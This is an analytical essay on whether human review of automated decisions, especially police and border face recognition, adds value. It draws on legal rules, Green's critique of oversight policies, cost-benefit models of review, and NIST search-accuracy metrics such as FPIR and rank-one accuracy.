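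This freedom is narrower for face recognition, because the Act sets tighter limits on decisions that use especially sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies someone. A company generally needs either the person's explicit consent or both a contractual or legal basis and a substantial public interest. The police need either explicit consent or a law that requires or authorizes the decision.

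The police can also withhold the safeguards when necessary, for example to protect an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A suspect may therefore get a human review without knowing about it or having a chance to mention an alibi.

Indiana has the clearest rule in favour of corroboration. Police there who use face recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a lineup unless they have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime (Counsel Stack, *Use of facial recognition technology*, 2026). The rule took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025). Having more people agree that two faces look alike would not meet this requirement. Under a neighbouring section, a defendant who claims that a witness picked the wrong person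 can generally use a breach of the lineup rules as supporting evidence (Counsel Stack, 2026). However, the rule doesn't specify how strong the other evidence must be, and it doesn't cover arrests made without a lineup.

### Green's objection

The best-known criticism of these laws is *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), though Green shares many of their supporters' worries about automation. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". None of those seven, which included a Washington State law on government use of face recognition, defined the term precisely.

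Green first objects that people mostly can't do what these policies require. Officials in high-stakes settings such as criminal courts can usually override an algorithm already, but they often do so badly. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. Explaining an algorithm's reasoning can make people trust its wrong answers more. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, persists even after training and explicit instructions to check its answers. In Carragher and Hancock's later experiments, volunteers likewise overturned an accurate machine's correct answers and missed its easy mistakes.

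Green also argues that an ineffective reviewer can do harm by making a bad system seem acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court doubted the program's accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score serves no purpose if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does change one, the court's doubts still apply.

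Review can also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a face match, the companies behind the system blamed its operators. The police chief later blamed "a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they had chosen to use the technology. This is a serious problem for the accountability argument, because a rule that gives a person final approval may make a junior employee answer for decisions made much higher up.

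Green does not want governments to respond by letting algorithms decide alone. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency would need approval before using the algorithm. If officials would trust an algorithm only with frequent human overrides, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

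### Replies to Green

Some defenders of review answer that newer laws require more than token review. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns whether a person took part in the decision, with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) makes a similar point, citing draft European Commission guidelines under which an organization can't take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a person who can't overturn its output.

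This addresses Green's complaint about token reviewers, but not his evidence about reviewers with real authority. The AI Act requires designers to help people stay aware of automation bias, but awareness has not been enough to prevent it. A stricter definition also does not guarantee stricter practice. In its draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reports evidence that organizations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

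The argument from procedural fairness is harder for Green to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on reviewers being accurate. A person may deserve a hearing even if hearings seldom change the decision. Green's practical objection is that a right to human intervention leaves it to people already harmed by a decision to challenge it, and many of them don't know about the right or can't afford to use it. That is a reason to make challenges easier, with clear notice and help for the people affected, as *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends, but it doesn't show that the right is worthless.

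Green's evidence weakens the argument for corroboration less than it weakens the other arguments for keeping review. Most of that evidence concerns people who had to decide whether an algorithm's answer was right, or how much weight to give it. Indiana's rule depends on whether the police have evidence besides a face match, which a court can check afterwards, rather than on an officer's judgment of the match. Bias could still affect how hard officers look for evidence that the suspect is innocent, and how readily they accept weak evidence of guilt.

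A rule of this kind also works only if the police follow it. A *Washington Post* investigation, cited in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025), found that officers routinely arrested the software's most likely match without first investigating for themselves, even though they described such matches as only leads.

### Those who reject both accuracy and review

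Guariglia, who writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sees this record as one more reason to ban police face recognition altogether. The group considers the technology too dangerous for police use "whether it is fully accurate or not". Green reaches the same conclusion about Detroit's system. Besides its errors, he objects to its effect on civil liberties and its use to monitor Black residents, and he argues that no form of human oversight could make it acceptable.

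Higher accuracy doesn't answer an objection to surveillance and may even strengthen it, because a system that never made mistakes would be better at tracking people. Careful human review wouldn't answer it either, because it would protect people only from false matches, and a correct match can also be an intrusion, for example if it identifies someone at a protest.

A ban would also have drawbacks. The Federation of American Scientists reports that police in New Delhi used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and that New York police made 2,878 arrests as a result of using it in the first five years. These figures don't show how many of the children or suspects the police would have found without it, or how many of the arrests were justified. The Federation prefers strict rules on how police use the results, with restrictions where the likely harm outweighs the benefit.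 It disagrees with Guariglia largely about whether police can be relied on to follow such rules, and how much surveillance is acceptable even if they do. Comparing the accuracy of people and machines can't settle either question.

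## The case for judging review by what it adds

A third position judges human review by comparing outcomes with and without it. A reviewer who is less accurate than the software may still be worth keeping if she catches its most harmful mistakes, while a more accurate one may add nothing if she makes the same errors as the software, such as confusing the same lookalikes. On this view, an organization has to work out what its reviewers change, which it can't learn by comparing their accuracy with the software's.

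Most experiments don't show whether a person improves an AI's work. Of the 1,955 results in the newer meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, only 171 came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The others show only whether AI improves a person's work.

### When review pays

Suppose that face recognition software reports a match, and the police will act on it unless a reviewer rejects it. Let p be the share of reported matches that are true, h the chance that the reviewer confirms a true match, and a the chance that the reviewer confirms a false one. (Here a describes the reviewer, not the machine.) Without review, the police act on every false match. A reviewer stops a share 1 − a of the false matches, but also throws away a share 1 − h of the true ones. If the reviewer's time is free, review pays when:

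(1 − p)(1 − a) × (cost of a false match) > p(1 − h) × (cost of a lost true match)

The table shows this calculation for an invented reviewer who confirms 90 percent of true matches (h = 0.9) and 20 percent of false ones (a = 0.2).

| Share of matches that are true (p) | False matches stopped per 1,000 | True matches lost per 1,000 | Review pays if a false match costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
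| 0.5 | 400 | 50 | 0.125 times a lost true match |
| 0.9 | 80 | 90 | 1.1 times |
| 0.99 | 8 | 99 | 12 times |
| 0.999 | 0.8 | 99.9 | 125 times |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. When half the matches are false, she is worth having even if a false match is much less serious than losing a true one. When 99 percent are true, she throws away about 12 true matches for every false one she stops. Her review could still be worthwhile for the police if a false match means months in jail for an innocent person and a lost one means an unsolved shoplifting case. It would do much more harm than good in an app that sorts holiday photographs. The same software can belong in different rows in different places, because p depends partly on how many of the people it searches for are in the gallery.

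The cost of reviewing each match belongs on the right-hand side of the condition. At p = 0.99, the police would pay for 125 reviews to stop one false match.

The formula also shows that when nearly all matches are true, rejecting fewer true matches can help more than catching more false ones. At p = 0.99, a reviewer who caught every false match but still rejected a tenth of the true ones would lower the break-even figure only from about 12 to 10. It would fall to 1.2 if the reviewer still missed a fifth of the false matches but rejected just 1 percent of the true ones. Training reviewers to be more suspicious could therefore make review less worthwhile if it led them to reject more true matches.

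The condition also applies to reviewers who don't look at photographs. An investigator who checks alibis has her own values of h and a, which may be much better than those of a colleague who looks at the two faces again. But the condition leaves out the value of a fair hearing and of having somebody to answer for the decision. People who care about those can count them as benefits of review, or treat them as requirements that no saving can outweigh.

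### Why beating people doesn't settle the question

If the two mistakes are equally serious, review is worthwhile when the reviewer is right more often than the machine. The machine is right about a share p of its matches, and the reviewer is right about a share ph + (1 − p)(1 − a) of them. A test of people against machines can therefore show whether review is worthwhile, but only if the two mistakes are equally serious, the test uses the same kinds of cases that reviewers see, and it measures reviewers as they will work, including any effect the machine's answer has on their judgment.

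Beating human accuracy is not enough to justify removing review. At p = 0.99, the machine is right about 990 of its 1,000 matches and the hypothetical reviewer about 899. If a false match does 20 times as much harm as a lost true one, the ten false matches do 200 units of harm without review. With review, two false matches get through and 99 true ones are lost, which does 139 units of harm. The reviewer therefore reduces the harm by about 30 percent despite being less accurate than the machine.

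A machine doesn't have to beat people to justify removing review, either. Suppose a test has 1,000 mated pairs and 1,000 non-mated pairs. The machine accepts 900 mated pairs and 100 non-mated ones, so it is 90 percent accurate. People accept 950 mated pairs and 95 non-mated ones, so they are about 93 percent accurate. Suppose also that the machine wrongly accepts all 95 of the non-mated pairs that people do. A reviewer who checks the machine's 1,000 matches would then stop only 5 false ones and reject about 45 true ones. The organization should drop this review unless a false match does more than nine times as much harm as a lost true one. People do better on the test mostly because they recognize mated pairs that the machine rejects, and a reviewer who checks only matches never sees those pairs.

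Both examples use invented values of h and a, and real values can be worse. In a test by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained volunteers confirmed only 67 percent of true pairs.

### When a reviewer's knowledge changes nothing

A common defence of review is that people know things the machine doesn't. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) reply that this knowledge is useful only if it changes what somebody does.

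Suppose an AI puts a patient's chance of pneumonia at 60 percent. A radiologist's opinion would raise this to 80 percent if she sees signs of the disease, or lower it to 30 percent if she doesn't. If needless treatment and missed disease are equally bad, the doctor treats anyone above 50 percent, so a negative opinion changes the decision. If missing the disease is five times as bad, the doctor treats anyone above about 17 percent, which includes this patient whatever the radiologist thinks. If needless treatment is five times as bad, the doctor treats only patients above about 83 percent, which excludes this one either way. The radiologist knows just as much in all three cases, but asking her is useful only when the two mistakes are equally bad.

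Shah and colleagues call the missing quantity boundary regret, the expected loss from sticking with the machine's decision after hearing the reviewer's opinion. In the example where both errors are equally bad, treating the patient after a negative opinion would be right 30 percent of the time and not treating 70 percent, so the regret is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The radiologist gives a negative opinion 40 percent of the time, and a positive one changes nothing, so consulting the radiologist is worth 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16 more correct decisions per 100 such patients. Shah and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that the value of consulting someone always equals the average boundary regret, provided the decision-maker has a fixed list of options and revises probabilities correctly.

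A test of the idea used 500 chest X-rays, an AI classifier and five radiologists who had each looked for five conditions. When missed diseases and false alarms were weighted equally, the X-rays on which a radiologist's opinion most improved the AI's prediction also tended to have the most boundary regret. The correlation averaged 0.48 across the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When a missed disease counted five times as much as a false alarm, the link disappeared (−0.05). When a false alarm counted five times as much as a missed disease, 18 of the 25 combinations had no case in which the radiologist's opinion would have changed the decision.

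This matters most to an organization that can review only some cases. With equal costs and enough time to review one X-ray in ten, choosing the cases with the highest predicted boundary regret raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. Choosing the cases on which the radiologist was likely to be most informative raised it by 4.6 points, only slightly more than the 3.9 points from choosing at random. A much simpler method, choosing the cases nearest the treatment threshold, raised it by 7.4 points.

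The gains would probably be much smaller with a strong AI. Reviewing half the cases raised accuracy by 33 points, so this AI can't have been more than 67 percent accurate on its own. The experiment also defined the correct answer as the majority view of the other four radiologists, so it measured agreement among colleagues rather than whether patients were ill.

Boundary regret can never be negative, because an ideal decision-maker ignores useless advice. Real reviewers, however, can do harm, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of one way this happens. In the model, the benefit of combining a person with an AI is the value of the new information minus a penalty for using it badly. The penalty comes from correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence.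 For example, a doctor who suspects a disease after reading a blood test might take the AI's agreement as confirmation, even though the AI relied on the same test.

If people combined information perfectly, including a person who knew anything the AI didn't would always help. But if people show correlation neglect, treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent, an improving AI eventually does better alone than with a person, unless people also get better at using it. This result comes from a theoretical model, not a study of real doctors. It suggests that the choice of evidence matters more than the number of opinions, because correlation neglect does no harm when the person and the AI use entirely separate evidence.

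A second, independent judgment can also add far more than you would expect from either judge's accuracy alone. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If only one of them is consulted and flags a patient, the patient has a 6.5 percent chance of being ill, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient independently, the chance is 83 percent.

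### Averaging two opinions

When reviewers make the final decision, their mistakes replace the machine's correct answers. Averaging gives their judgment only half the weight. Phillips and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit of averaging a person's ratings with an algorithm's scores fell steadily as the gap between their accuracies grew (a correlation of −0.90). Their proximal accuracy rule is to combine two judges only if they are about equally accurate. Averaging beats the better judge only within a range of accuracy gaps called the critical fusion zone.

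On the study's main test, the zone extended to a gap of 0.092 in AUC. Phillips and colleagues also reanalysed the 20 difficult pairs from the 2018 experiment, using that experiment's best algorithm, which had an AUC of 0.958. On those pairs the zone extended to 0.188, so even a person with an AUC of 0.77 could help. The limit evidently depends on the faces, the people and the algorithm, so an organization can't simply use the limit from a published test.

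When everyone was paired with the machine, 18 of the 73 people, or about 25 percent, made the result on the main test worse than the machine's own. The worst pairing had an AUC of 0.874, compared with 0.947 for the machine alone. The average across all pairings was still higher, at 0.962. On the 20 difficult pairs, however, a minority of poor performers lowered the average to 0.944, below the machine's 0.958.

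Phillips and colleagues got better results by averaging a person's answer with the machine's only when the person was within the zone, and otherwise using the machine's answer alone. This raised the average on the main test to 0.969 and guaranteed that no result was worse than the machine's. The policy is sensible, but they chose the zone's limit by trying different values on the same data and keeping the best one, so it might work less well with new people. An employer would also have to test every reviewer before knowing whose opinion to include.

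### What people can add to a much better machine

The algorithm in the main test dates from 2015, and the one used on the 20 difficult pairs from 2017. Phillips and colleagues' results therefore don't show how wide the zone would be with a current system, but a simple model gives a rough idea.

*Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* describes a model of two people who share their judgments and how confident they are in them. If their sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, the pair's sensitivity is:

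(s₁ + s₂) / √2

The same formula applies to the d′ of two judges' averaged ratings if the judges' errors are independent, normally distributed and equal in variance. The average beats the better judge only if the weaker judge's d′ is more than about 41 percent (√2 − 1) of the stronger judge's. The table converts this threshold into AUC.

| Machine's AUC | Lowest AUC at which a person would help | Width of the zone | Most that anyone could add |
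|---|---|---|---|
| 0.947 | 0.748 | 0.199 | 0.053 |
| 0.99 | 0.832 | 0.158 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 0.9999 | 0.938 | 0.062 | 0.0001 |

The model predicts a zone of 0.195 for the 2017 algorithm, close to the 0.188 that Phillips and colleagues found. It predicts 0.199 for the 2015 algorithm, more than twice the actual figure of 0.092, perhaps because the people and the algorithm did poorly on the same pairs. As machines improve, the zone shrinks but doesn't disappear, while the possible benefit shrinks much faster.

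The best mugshot algorithm of March 2026 missed 1 match in 500 at a false match rate of one in a million. That gives it a d′ of about 7.6, so a person would need a d′ of about 3.2 to improve on it by averaging. Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers scored 1.81, though on much harder pairs. Taken at face value, the model implies that averaging one of them with this algorithm would raise its misses from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 37 at the same false match rate.

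Most of that damage comes from giving a weak judge's opinion equal weight. If each opinion were weighted in proportion to the judge's sensitivity, the same volunteer would cut the misses to about 1 in 1,000. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has checked whether human ratings follow a normal curve out to one error in a million. A correlation of about 0.24 between the volunteer's errors and the algorithm's would eliminate the gain, so some newer methods estimate the correlation and adjust for it. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* describes one that also gives more weight to more confident judgments.

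Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured such correlations in a different task. They had 145 people and several neural networks identify objects in the same distorted photographs. Confidence was correlated at about 0.7 between two people or two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network. As a result, a network that was more accurate than people could sometimes gain more from a human partner than from a second network, provided the person's accuracy wasn't too far below its own.

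That comparison is useful because an organization that drops human review can spend the money on something else, such as a second algorithm, a better photograph or a fingerprint check. Shah and colleagues note that their method can put a value on any of these, so the organization should compare human review with them as well as with doing nothing.

The correlation may also rise over time. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* argues that as AI learns from more of the information people use, its predictions will become both more accurate and more like theirs. Human predictions would then deserve little weight in typical cases, though they might still deserve a lot in unusual ones, such as forecasts made during a pandemic, when past data are a poor guide.

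Ordinary reviewers probably add very little to the best current algorithms when comparing two good photographs. They may add more when an image is poor or when they know something it doesn't show.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Selective review is an option between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. The machine decides the cases where its confidence score is high and passes the rest to a person.

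Suppose that the software makes 1,000 matches, ten of them false, and that eight of those ten are among the 100 matches with the lowest similarity scores. If the hypothetical reviewer checked only those 100, they would stop about six false matches and wrongly reject about nine true ones. That review would be worthwhile if accepting a false match did more than 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. Checking the other 900 would stop one or two more false matches and wrongly reject about 90 true ones, so it would be worthwhile only if accepting a false match did more than 56 times as much harm. An average over all 1,000 matches hides this difference. The example assumes, generously, that the reviewer is as good at the doubtful cases as at the easy ones.

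*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on letting a system decline to answer for a fixed penalty. If the penalty for declining is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, the system should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is more than one in ten.

Chow's rule ignores who handles the case next. If the person would find it just as hard, passing it on achieves nothing. Learning to defer tries to solve this by training the system on cases that people have also judged. For each new case, the system estimates how likely the machine and the person are to be wrong, and defers to the person only if the expected improvement justifies consulting them. Amin and colleagues point out that the person usually receives the case without the machine's answer. This should prevent correlation neglect, but the methods assume that people will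 keep judging as they did in the training data, even if they now see only difficult cases.

Learning to defer also needs enough human judgments to learn from. In Shah and colleagues' X-ray experiment, a simple version had only about 350 images for each combination of radiologist and condition. When missed diseases and false alarms counted equally and one case in ten was reviewed, it raised accuracy by 2.9 points, less than choosing cases at random did. When a missed disease counted five times as much as a false alarm, it did nearly as well as the best method.

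Estévez-Almenzara, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) tested a simpler approach in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*. Two neural networks judged 5,460 pairs of faces and together were 93.5 percent accurate. The researchers simulated sending pairs to groups of three people, starting with those on which the networks disagreed or were least certain. For a tenth of the cost of having people judge every pair, this raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Without that prioritization, the same spending raised accuracy by only 0.4 points.

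People in this study were especially good at catching false matches. The groups repeated only six of the 126 that at least one network made. This result is encouraging for review, but the networks were academic rather than leading commercial ones, and weaker networks may make mistakes that are easier to spot. People also judged only 180 of the roughly 5,100 pairs that both networks had got right, so there was little evidence of how many correct answers reviewers would wrongly overturn. The researchers also treated both kinds of mistake as equally serious, which few police forces or border agencies would do.

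Selective review depends on the machine's errors falling among its low-confidence decisions. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that one face recognition algorithm's errors clustered near its threshold, and suggests sending only uncertain cases to people. But it also cites evidence that very accurate algorithms sometimes match people of different sexes or races. If such a match gets a high score, selective review lets it through, although almost anyone would have caught it. An identical twin or a close lookalike can get a high score too. To find out how many high-confidence errors it is missing, an organization has to check a random sample of high-confidence decisions, and it needs a way to establish the truth that doesn't rely on looking at the same two faces.

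## Whether a one-to-one score predicts one-to-many search

An impostor gets through a passport gate only if he resembles the passport's owner, but a police search can return a lookalike from among millions of photos. Even an excellent one-to-one score is therefore a poor basis for removing the people who check search results.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) explains that developers had to show high accuracy in one-to-one verification before they could enter the one-to-many evaluation, so NIST does not treat one-to-one accuracy as a substitute for search tests.

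### How false matches multiply

Suppose that the person in the probe is not in the gallery, so any match is a mistake. Each comparison has a probability FMR of producing a false match, and a probability 1 − FMR of correctly producing none. If the N comparisons are independent, the probability that all of them are correct is (1 − FMR)ᴺ. The probability of at least one false match is therefore:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

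The FPIR is almost equal to N × FMR when that product is small, so a gallery ten times as large produces a false match about ten times as often. In *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) gives the example of a casino that checks its guests against photographs of 500 known cheats. At an FMR of one in a million, the FPIR is about 1 in 2,000. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the casino can expect about five false alarms, which its staff could easily check.

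The table shows what happens as the gallery grows and the threshold stays the same. The last column gives the FMR that would keep the FPIR at 0.3 percent, or about one false alarm in 333 searches.

| People in the gallery | FPIR at an FMR of 1 in a million | Average false matches per search | FMR needed for an FPIR of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 0.0005 | 1 in 170,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 1 in 3.3 million |
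| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 1 in 33 million |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 | 1 in 333 million |
| 1,600,000 | 80% | 1.6 | 1 in 533 million |
| 12,000,000 | over 99.99% | 12 | 1 in 4 billion |

With a database of 1.6 million entries, a system that wrongly matches one in a million pairs of strangers would return a false match in four out of five searches for people who aren't in it. To keep the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at 0.3 percent, the system would need a false match rate (FMR) of about 1.9 in a billion, more than 500 times lower.

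Raising the threshold would achieve this but miss more true matches, and a one-to-one score at a single threshold isn't enough to calculate how many more. The best mugshot algorithm of March 2026 missed about 1 true match in 500 at an FMR of one in a million. If its scores for matching and non-matching pairs followed normal curves of equal width, it would miss about 1 in 24 at an FMR of 1.9 in a billion. The real figure could be much better or worse, because scores may not follow a normal curve so far from the average.

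Such a low FMR is also hard to check directly. Even if the algorithm made no false matches, a tester would need about 1.6 billion independent comparisons to be 95 percent confident that its FMR was below 1.9 in a billion. Photographs of 57,000 people provide that many pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each person appears in almost 57,000 of them. A few people with very ordinary faces could account for most of the errors.

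### Why the formula is only approximate

All the comparisons in a search use the same probe, and some probes are much more likely than others to match strangers. According to Grother, false matches become more common when the image has very low resolution or the head is turned. Suppose a gallery holds a million people, the average FMR is one in a million, and 1 percent of probes cause all the false matches. Each of those probes matches about 100 strangers and the other probes match nobody, so the FPIR is 1 percent instead of the 63 percent the formula predicts.

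The formula can also underestimate false matches. People of the same sex, age and ancestry tend to look more alike than two people chosen at random, and a search compares the probe with everyone in the gallery who shares all three. Grother reports that, at a threshold with a nominal FMR of 1 in 33,000, a 2023 algorithm had an actual FMR of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

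Grother proposes replacing the single FMR with a table of how often strangers match within each group and between groups. The tester then combines this table with the make-up of the gallery and of the people being searched for. In his worked example, a gallery contains 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. Strangers within the smaller group match once in 100,000 comparisons, strangers within the larger group match once in ten million, and nobody matches across groups. For people who are not in the gallery, the FPIR is about 20 percent in the smaller group and 0.8 percent in the larger one. A thousand searches for such people from each group would produce about 208 false positives in total, 200 of them from the smaller group.

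The average FMR across those searches is about one in a million, so the simple formula predicts an FPIR of about 10 percent. This is right for the 2,000 searches as a whole but badly wrong for each group separately. It would also be wrong overall if the police searched mainly for people in the smaller group.

NIST has found differences of this size in real algorithms. In one test described by Grother, NIST chose a threshold that gave an FPIR of about 1 in 500 for Eastern European women. When one algorithm searched for East Asian women at that threshold, about 1 in 16 searches wrongly returned another East Asian woman. The size of the difference varies considerably between algorithms, so a buyer may be able to avoid much of the problem by choosing a different algorithm.

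Close relatives are harder to deal with. Grother lists twins and siblings among the causes of very high scores for the wrong person in a gallery of 12 million, and NIST (2022) separately evaluated how well algorithms tell twins apart. About 0.7 percent of Americans are identical twins. If the software can't distinguish them and half the population is in the gallery, about 0.35 percent of searches for people who aren't in the gallery will return their twin. That alone would exceed the 0.3 percent limit, and raising the threshold would help only if it also excluded many genuine matches.

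Clerical errors can make a system look worse than it is. If one person appears in the gallery under two names, a correct match to the second name counts as a false positive.

Grother also reports that the FPIR of some algorithms stays roughly constant as N changes. An algorithm can achieve this by adjusting each score to the rest of the gallery, for example by requiring the best match to stand out from the runners-up. The formula then overstates the risk of false positives in a large gallery. But two photographs now get a different score in a search than they would on their own, so a one-to-one test can't measure how well the adjustment works.

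### Searches with and without a threshold

The need for a reviewer also depends on whether the software's owner has set a threshold (NIST calls this identification) or turned the threshold off (investigation). NIST's 2019 report describes two common uses of identification and one of investigation, and how often each needs a person.

| | Admitting members | Checking a watchlist | Investigating a crime |
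|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A gym or cruise ship | Spotting a second application for a driving licence | A photograph from the scene |
| Mode | Identification | Identification | Investigation |
| Usual correct answer | One person | Nobody | Unknown in advance |
| When a person checks | After a rejection | After an alert | Always |

In the first two uses, the error rates determine how much work the reviewers have. A low FPIR could justify employing fewer people to check watchlist alerts, but not removing the reviewer from an investigation, where every search returns somebody.

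An operator can easily switch between the modes by changing the threshold. Grother gives the example of a search with Clearview AI, a company that sells face recognition to police. The search returns nothing at a threshold of 45, but the operator can lower it to 42 and get two leads. The empty result was some evidence that the person wasn't in the gallery. An operator who keeps lowering the threshold until somebody appears is running an investigation, and the FPIR at the original threshold no longer applies.

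### What rank-one accuracy leaves out

Developers often advertise rank-one accuracy, a closed-set score that measures how often the right person comes first in mated searches, which are searches for someone who is in the gallery. An algorithm with perfect rank-one accuracy and no threshold will still return the wrong person every time it searches for someone who isn't in the gallery.

Grother states this assumption when he discusses how accurate face recognition is. He writes that a search "will succeed 100% of the time" if the algorithm is a leading recent one, the image is reasonably good and recent, and the database contains a true match, with caveats for problems such as twins. Police looking for an unknown suspect usually can't tell whether the database contains a match.

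Rank-one accuracy also counts a search as correct when the right person scores barely higher than the alternatives. In NIST's 2019 report, the best algorithms failed to put the right person first in only about 0.1 percent of searches of a database of 12 million people. Yet for at least 5 percent of images, the right person often came first with a score too weak to distinguish from a stranger's, and NIST considered human judgment necessary. A reviewer would still see the right person at the top of the list, but an automatic system with a strict threshold would return nobody. Removing the reviewer could therefore have raised the miss rate from about 0.1 percent to about 5 percent.

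A more recent example is iris recognition, which identifies people by the patterns in their eyes. A NIST results page updated in May 2026 gives all the relevant error rates for one algorithm tested with a gallery of 500,000 people.

| Images used | Missed at rank one, no threshold | FNIR at an FPIR of 1% | FNIR at an FPIR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both eyes | 0.37% | 0.51% | 0.61% |
| One eye | 0.83% | 1.2% | 11.3% |

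A search using one eye has a rank-one accuracy of 99.2 percent, close to the 99.6 percent for both eyes. But at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.1 percent, the one-eye search misses 18 times as many people. These figures don't measure how well any algorithm recognizes faces, but rank-one and threshold scores can differ in the same way in a face search.

Rank-based scores can also give the impression that gallery size hardly matters. In NIST's 2019 results, an algorithm from the company NEC left the right person out of the top 50 in 0.08 percent of searches of 640,000 people and 0.09 percent of searches of 12 million. The larger gallery had almost 19 times as many people, so at a fixed threshold the simple formula would predict almost 19 times as many false matches.

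### What NIST's face searches have found

According to NIST, search algorithms' error rates fell about a hundredfold between 2010 and 2018, when the best rank-one miss rate for a gallery of 12 million people was 0.12 percent. In July 2024, ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* reported a false negative identification rate (FNIR) of 0.15 percent for NEC. This result is stronger than a direct comparison with the 2018 figure suggests, because the test fixed the false positive rate, although the galleries may have differed.

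Headlines about these tests are easy to misread. In February 2023, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that the company Idemia had correctly matched "99.88 percent of 12 million faces". Twelve million is the number of faces in the gallery the algorithm searched, not the number of people it had to find. In the 2019 report, NIST calculated its miss rates from 154,549 searches, so a miss rate of 0.12 percent would mean about 185 misses.

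With so few failures, mistakes in the test data also matter. When NIST gave NEC's algorithm only the most recent photograph of each person, it failed to rank the right person first in 0.31 percent of searches. After NIST excluded clerical errors, side views and pictures without faces, the figure fell to 0.13 percent. The lower figure is a fairer measure of the algorithm, but the higher one may be closer to what a police force would experience if its records contain the same kinds of mistake.

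IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its latest algorithm had come first in most of NIST's search tests, including one with mugshots of 12 million people. On photographs from visas and borders, it made over 40 percent fewer errors than the company's 2025 entry. The announcement gives no FNIR or FPIR for either test. A buyer can conclude that the algorithm is among the best available, but can't calculate how many suspects it would miss or how many innocent people it would return.

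In NIST's June 2026 presentation, Grother describes putting a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people and searching for it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with high scores, from photographs taken up to 17 years later and from one in full profile. None found him from another photograph, and only one found him from a third, ranking him 15th. The successes are impressive, but every search had a true match to find, so none tested whether the algorithms can reject strangers.

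The presentation also gives results for growing children, from 3.8 million searches of a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs. After ten years, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5 percent of girls and 22.3 percent of boys whose gallery photographs dated from their early teens. It did best with people aged 30 to 60 in their gallery photographs, and some other algorithms did much better with teenagers. Still, a score of 99.9 percent on adult mugshots would have poorly predicted whether this algorithm could find a missing child after ten years.

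### Predicting whether the person is in the gallery

One possible way to spot a false match is to check where the top-ranked person's other photographs rank. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, point out that real galleries often hold several photographs of the same person. The wrong person may come first because one of his photographs happens to share the probe's lighting, expression or beard, but his other photographs should then rank much lower. If he is the person in the probe, they should also rank near the top.

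To test this, the researchers used each person's newest photograph as the probe and four others as gallery images. They ran every search twice, once with the person's photographs in the gallery and once without. They then trained a small neural network to tell the two cases apart, using only the ranks of the other three photographs of the person whose photograph came first.

For mugshots of African-American men, the network was right 97.7 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for a threshold on the similarity score. Its accuracy was still 93.3 percent when the researchers shrank the probe to 28 by 28 pixels. But the method depends on a good face recognition model. With FaceNet, an older model, it did little better than guessing on the shrunken images.

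The network's advantage over a threshold may be smaller than these figures suggest. Bhatta and colleagues chose a threshold intended to allow one false positive in 10,000, and a different one might have been more accurate overall. Overall accuracy also combines both kinds of error. Half the searches had a true match, so if the network's mistakes were split evenly between the two kinds, it would wrongly accept a match for about 2.3 percent of absent people, over seven times the 0.3 percent limit.

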